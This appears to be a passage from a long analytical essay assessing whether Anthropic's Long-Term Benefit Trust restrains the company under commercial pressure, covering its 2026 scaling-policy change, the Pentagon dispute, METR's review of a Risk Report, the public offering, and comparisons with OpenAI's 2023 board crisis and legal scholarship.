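This matters most if the trustees do too little. Suppose they left a board seat empty for two years and ignored repeated warnings about weak safety tests. Anthropic could sue them, but its executives would have more freedom with passive trustees. The founders would have the same reason not to sue. Large investors might sue if they thought the neglect threatened the company's value, but they would be unlikely to spend money on making the trustees stricter.

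Investors would have more reason to sue trustees who did too much. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission. One forum commenter wondered whether this obliged the trustees to make sure the company made money. An investor could argue that it did, and that trustees who kept pressing to delay a profitable model had broken the agreement. A court might well reject this, since the same sentence requires the trustees to consider the mission and the people the company affects. But defending the case could take months, and that prospect might make a cautious trustee hesitate.

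The same wording could support a case against passive trustees, because it requires that they "must" use their powers, but there is no plaintiff with a reason to bring one. Anthropic and the trustees could name a retired judge or a safety organisation with no stake in the company as the trust's enforcer. The enforcer would need enough information to tell when the trustees were neglecting their duties, and a legal budget that Anthropic couldn't cut.

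## What the record shows about commercial pressure

The trust constrains Anthropic if the company gives up revenue, speed or investment because of it, including when executives only expect the trust to object. A decision to give these up doesn't by itself show that the trust constrained the company, because the founders might have made the same decision without it.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asked investors to find out who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. Sharma suggested that a company's finance chief should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch.

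We can roughly make that calculation for Anthropic from published figures. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Three months of growth therefore added about $5.2 billion. Losing that much once would have cost Anthropic about 4% of the $131 billion it had on hand. Some customers might also have left for good, but the company could have survived the delay.

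Anthropic could afford one careful delay, but a long slowdown would be much harder to afford. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the prospectus revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who seems to have counted more kinds of contract, put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Its contracts make sense only if it keeps growing very fast, so trustees who wanted it to stay a year behind its rivals would be asking it to abandon its business plan.

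### Why silence proves little

Suppose Dario Amodei plans to release a model in May, and a director chosen by the trust privately persuades him to wait until June. Anthropic announces a June release, and outsiders see an ordinary launch, even though the trust's director has helped the company resist commercial pressure.

Outsiders couldn't tell if a call from a director had changed a model's release date, because board minutes are confidential and the trust doesn't have to publish anything about its work. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little has to be public. She was talking about OpenAI, but the same is true of Anthropic.

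Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet about any costly intervention before it sold shares, since investors might have worried about another. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. But an example of the trustees changing a major decision would have been useful to Anthropic in the years when critics were calling the trust powerless.

The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against large conflicts than small ones. Anthropic has many employees and some outspoken former ones, and several of its internal documents have leaked. If the trustees had forced the company to cancel a model, the news would probably have come out by now, but news of a director's phone call probably wouldn't have.

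### Two decisions in one week

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment that might have slowed it down but refused to drop two others that were costing it government business.

On 24 February Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, the new version replaced that commitment with public goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular Risk Reports and some outside review.

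The same commentary describes a longer decline. Version 2.0, in October 2024, had already replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. SaferAI, a group that rates how well AI companies manage risk, responded by lowering its score for Anthropic to 1.9, down from 2.2. That took the company from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

Critics connect the 2026 change to money. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the binding commitment existed when the company was worth $4 billion, survived until it was worth $183 billion, and disappeared at $380 billion.

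This sequence is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it looks. A fast-growing company's value rises almost every year, so Anthropic would have been worth more than before whenever it changed its policy. The funding round closed on 12 February, twelve days before the change, so Anthropic already had the money. Investors may have known the change was coming, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

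More importantly, a binding pause could in future have stopped Anthropic from selling its best model while rivals kept selling theirs, and the new policy removed that possibility. The founders usually argue that a pause by one careful lab might only hand the lead to a less careful one, which supports the change. But the trustees are there partly to notice when Anthropic is relying on that argument because it is good for business.

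The board had to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so they presumably knew about it. Their advice is not public. *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, stresses that the commitment disappeared seven weeks before the trust's directors became a majority. But the trustees had been entitled to choose a majority since November 2024, and they lacked one largely because they were slow to fill seats.

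The trustees had some power in February too. The trust had chosen three of the six directors then serving, including Chris Liddell, who had joined eleven days earlier. If all three had voted against the new policy, the vote would have tied and the old policy would probably have stayed, unless Amodei already had the tie-breaking vote that he held by October. So at least one of the three probably accepted the change. The trustees may have thought it was right, or accepted it in return for the new power to approve certain Risk Reports. In either case, the trust did not preserve the commitment most likely to slow Anthropic down.

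The second decision concerned the US defence department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Amodei publicly rejected the department's final terms. The government then moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

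The refusal still had consequences eight months later, when Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the dangers it described to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The refusal also had some commercial benefits, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart that weekend. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, and a company concerned only with revenue would probably have looked for a compromise.

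This is the clearest case of Anthropic turning down money, but nothing on the public record connects it to the trust. Amodei refused in his own name, and the refusal fits views he had expressed for years. Richard Fontaine, then a trustee, had advised the Pentagon and would have been a useful person to consult, but it is not known whether anyone consulted him.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic cares more about staying at the frontier than about any particular customer. Losing the Pentagon's business didn't stop it from training better models, but a pause might have. That would mean Anthropic is willing to give up revenue for its principles but much less willing to slow down.

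### A resignation and a disputed risk report

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to ask investors for a record sum.

Amodei soon faced questions about it on television. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), a critical post on LessWrong, describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill everyone. Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

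The trustees have made no known public response, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed a release or its plans for the offering. Coxon may have raised the same concerns internally first. But Anthropic's published procedure for safety complaints gives employees no official way to reach the trustees, so they might have learned of even a well-founded warning through the news.

The other episode that autumn concerned evidence the trustees were supposed to receive. On 5 November METR, the evaluator that grew out of Paul Christiano's testing team, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that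 Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for such progress, and the company has a commercial reason to believe it hasn't reached that threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that using AI to improve AI was the core of its business plan and that it would lose to rivals if this failed.

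On 10 November, the day it began presenting the offering to investors, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

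Anthropic deserves credit for METR's access and the disclosure, since it could have kept the evaluators out. The trust's role is less clear. The trustees were due to receive the August report and could have demanded an outside review of it. If METR's work was the outside review described in the policy, the trustees must have approved METR as the reviewer. They may also have asked for the review themselves, though there is no public evidence that they did.

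The trustees would also have had some warning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed METR's questions about the report's methods in late October, so they were already public by then. Securities law gives a simpler explanation for the timing of Anthropic's disclosure, because a company that hides an important fact from investors just before selling them shares can face expensive lawsuits. Whatever the trustees did in private, METR's finding did not delay the offering, which went ahead nine days after the disclosure.

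### The public offering

The offering involved far more money than the other episodes. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to receive about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from the offering and the accompanying private stock sale. Anthropic kept the trust, which retained its Class T share.

Investors don't seem to have demanded a large discount because of the trust. The Associated Press notes that shareholders generally dislike structures that give a board more power at their expense. Yet Anthropic sold every share it offered at $83, and the stock closed its second day of trading at $88.91. Buyers may have thought that growth would outweigh any cost from the trust, or that safety was good for business. They may also have expected the trustees never to cost them much, which would be a poor sign for the trust.

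The trust's recorded concession was the "designated" seat, which the nominating committee and employees can now contest. The rule allowing this was in the charter that Anthropic proposed for the offering, but loops's account of the charter in force a few weeks earlier doesn't mention it. Since the rule weakened the rights of the trust's stock, the trustees probably had to agree to it.

The trustees' most consequential known act during the offering was to consent to a limit on their own power. They might have had good reasons, such as winning employees' support or securing something in return.

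Anthropic also used the offering to give away stock. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new public-purpose fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. That 5% was worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering. The board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

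This is a lot of money for stockholders to give up, and the trust-chosen majority on the board could help ensure that the fund grows. But Anthropic owns the fund, so it decides how to spend the money. The fund also gives Anthropic no reason to slow down, because it receives more stock only if the company becomes more valuable. A company could be generous with its profits while taking too many risks to earn them. There is no public evidence that the trustees proposed the fund or bargained for its size.

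Mowshowitz found less willingness in the prospectus to give up speed. He wrote that Anthropic would slow the development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry did too. A majority of directors has to sign a registration statement. If the board was still split three to three in late October, at least one of the trust's directors must have signed this one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

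OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board understood its powers but had underestimated how many people could make the decision impossible to carry out.

The case is an imperfect test of how safety fares against profit. As Stokel-Walker recalls, an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the directors would probably have faced at least as much pressure if they had fired him over a dangerous model, since delaying the model would also have cost investors and employees money.

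| Pressure on the board | OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' votes | They couldn't elect or remove directors | Founders can outvote public investors on three seats; the trust fills four |
| Investors' lawsuits | Some considered suing, but had weak grounds | Large, long-term holders can enforce the trust agreement |
| Employees' departure | Almost the whole staff threatened to leave | They could still leave, and they can vote on some changes to one seat |
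| Suppliers | OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft | Anthropic depends on several large companies, some of which own its stock |
| The chief executive's position | Altman had no controlling vote | Amodei and his co-founders control the general vote |
| Replacement of directors | Directors chose their own successors | Trustees choose successors for the trust's four seats |

The bottom row shows Anthropic's biggest improvement over OpenAI. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters needed only to persuade a few exhausted directors to resign and accept replacements. At Anthropic, if a Class T director resigned under pressure, the trustees would fill the seat. Employees and investors would have to persuade the trustees as well, or wait for the supermajority needed to override them.

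Limiting investors' votes only partly protects a board from commercial pressure. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees had a vote on OpenAI's board in 2023. But Microsoft supplied the computing power and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, so the employees could credibly threaten to continue the same work elsewhere. Anthropic's charter can't prevent a cloud company from making the same offer.

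Anthropic's suppliers are at least more varied. If Amazon objected to a decision by the trustees, Anthropic could in principle buy more computing power from Google or others. But large contracts take years to replace, and some suppliers have several kinds of influence. Zinner points out that Broadcom supplies computing equipment, has offered to finance some of the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale. Google's purchase brought in about $10 billion, but it cut the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Suppliers like these have good reason to object if a delayed model leaves their machines idle.

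The trust agreement also gives some people a right to enforce it in court, which OpenAI's investors lacked. According to Sharma, who read the version Anthropic filed in October, outside investors can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the case. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share. These requirements will exclude most short-term activists, and Amazon and Google don't seem to qualify through their non-voting stock. But Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, so the people the trust supervises could take the trustees to court. The trustees can enforce it too, which would help them if the company ignored its obligations.

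Going public adds a pressure that OpenAI's directors didn't face. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, employees could see the value of their shares fall within hours. The fall would not change anyone's votes, but it would make the decision much harder for the trustees to explain to the staff.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has since changed its governance, including by giving a safety committee the power to halt a release. In September 2026 it also appointed Paul Christiano, the only technical safety researcher ever to sit on Anthropic's trust, to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. He can also attend the commercial board's meetings, but can't vote.

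### What legal scholars expect

Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons from the OpenAI crisis in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). One was that a company serious about its social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Another was that even creative structures would struggle to contain the profit motive.

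Tallarita connected the second lesson to "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They explained it with takeovers. Suppose a factory spends extra money to avoid polluting a river. A buyer who doesn't care about the river can earn more from the factory and so offer more for its shares. Each small shareholder may prefer a clean river but knows one refusal won't stop the sale, so almost everyone sells. The factory starts polluting, even though most of its former owners would have voted against polluting.

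Anthropic has largely blocked this route, because a buyer could acquire every Class A share and still not control the board. But a company can drift from its mission without a takeover. It signs a large computing contract, needs more revenue to pay for it, releases models faster to earn that revenue, and then needs a larger contract to train the next model. Each step can look reasonable to directors who care about the mission, and no single decision is an obvious point for the trustees to object.

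Tallarita's first lesson is more troubling for Anthropic. The offering strictly limited outside investors but gave the founders, two of whom run the company, more formal power than they had before. The trust is the main limit on the executives, and the new rule for the designated seat weakened that limit.

Tallarita returned to the subject in November 2026, when he joined Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, on a Lawfare podcast about Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes their discussion of what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, which drew on Tallarita's research into stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights. Unequal votes protect the intentions of whoever holds the extra votes, so Anthropic's commitment is now safer from investors but depends more on seven founders not changing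 their minds.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard Law School, worry about the opposite problem in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profits, then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. They think this tension may be unmanageable and can explain why Anthropic gave investors a way to get rid of the trust.

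Their cautionary example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement left an independent board in charge of the social mission. In 2021 that board backed a decision to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, which then transferred the Israeli business to a local owner who would keep selling there. The board and Unilever ended up in court. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers.

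Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counted only three companies that had ever installed such guardians, Anthropic being the third. That is too few to predict much from. But the Ben & Jerry's board did impose a real cost on its owner, which Anthropic's trust is not known to have done. Its case suggests that a mission board may be able to challenge a profit-seeking company and still not win.

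Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, reached the harshest verdict. Her 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Anthropic with OpenAI and with Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure. All three claim that AI is too important to leave to commercial incentives alone. Lévesque concluded that they still resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", because training and running advanced models requires so much capital.

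The comparison with Google makes sense because a trust that mattered should make Anthropic behave differently from a company without one. But "any" is too strong, since Anthropic stuck to its Pentagon refusal even though it was expensive. Lévesque's conclusion is more convincing about the trust than about the company, because Amodei might also have refused at a company with an ordinary board.

Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who explained the Twitter example, takes a middle position. His opinion article *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), published after the filing, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". He told the Associated Press that the trust could hold the company accountable only up to a point, since the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. He thought the flow of information from a listed company could be as powerful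 a check as the trust. METR's findings give this some support, but METR is an outside evaluator that had special access, which ordinary disclosure rules don't require.

### The case for quiet influence

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trust should give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the mission "at key junctures". A trust could do this by choosing directors who already care about the mission, and by making executives more careful about what they bring to the board. Anthropic never promised that the trustees would regularly block its actions.

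American presidents have a similar kind of influence over Congress. A president who never vetoes a bill may be weak, or may have made it so clear which bills are unacceptable that Congress doesn't pass them. If Amodei dropped a plan because he expected the Class T directors to vote against it, the minutes would show no vote.

But a veto threat works only if the president wants something different from Congress and seems willing to act. For much of the period since 2023, the trust had empty seats on the board and only three trustees. Its directors have no public record of being more cautious about AI than Amodei, who had worked on AI safety for years before any of them joined. If he expected them to be about as worried as he was, he had no reason to change his plans because of them.

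The trust may have had more influence by protecting executives from investor pressure than by restraining what the executives did. During the Pentagon dispute in February 2026, only one director represented investors. Had investors chosen the majority, as they often do at heavily funded startups, some directors might have pressed Amodei to accept the government's terms, and he might have feared for his job. Because the trust filled those seats, he could refuse more safely. If that is what happened, Anthropic gave up revenue partly because of the trust, even though no trustee had to do anything.

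This is plausible, and it is the reading of the record most favorable to the trust. But it is a guess, since there is no evidence that any investor wanted Anthropic to give in. The protection it describes also works only when the executives want to do the right thing. When they wanted the scaling policy to give them more freedom to keep going, the same arrangement let them have it.

The trustees could make all this easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish a new report every year. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith". The trustees could use the annual commentary to name a release they had delayed or a contract they had argued against, even if they had to wait a year to do so.
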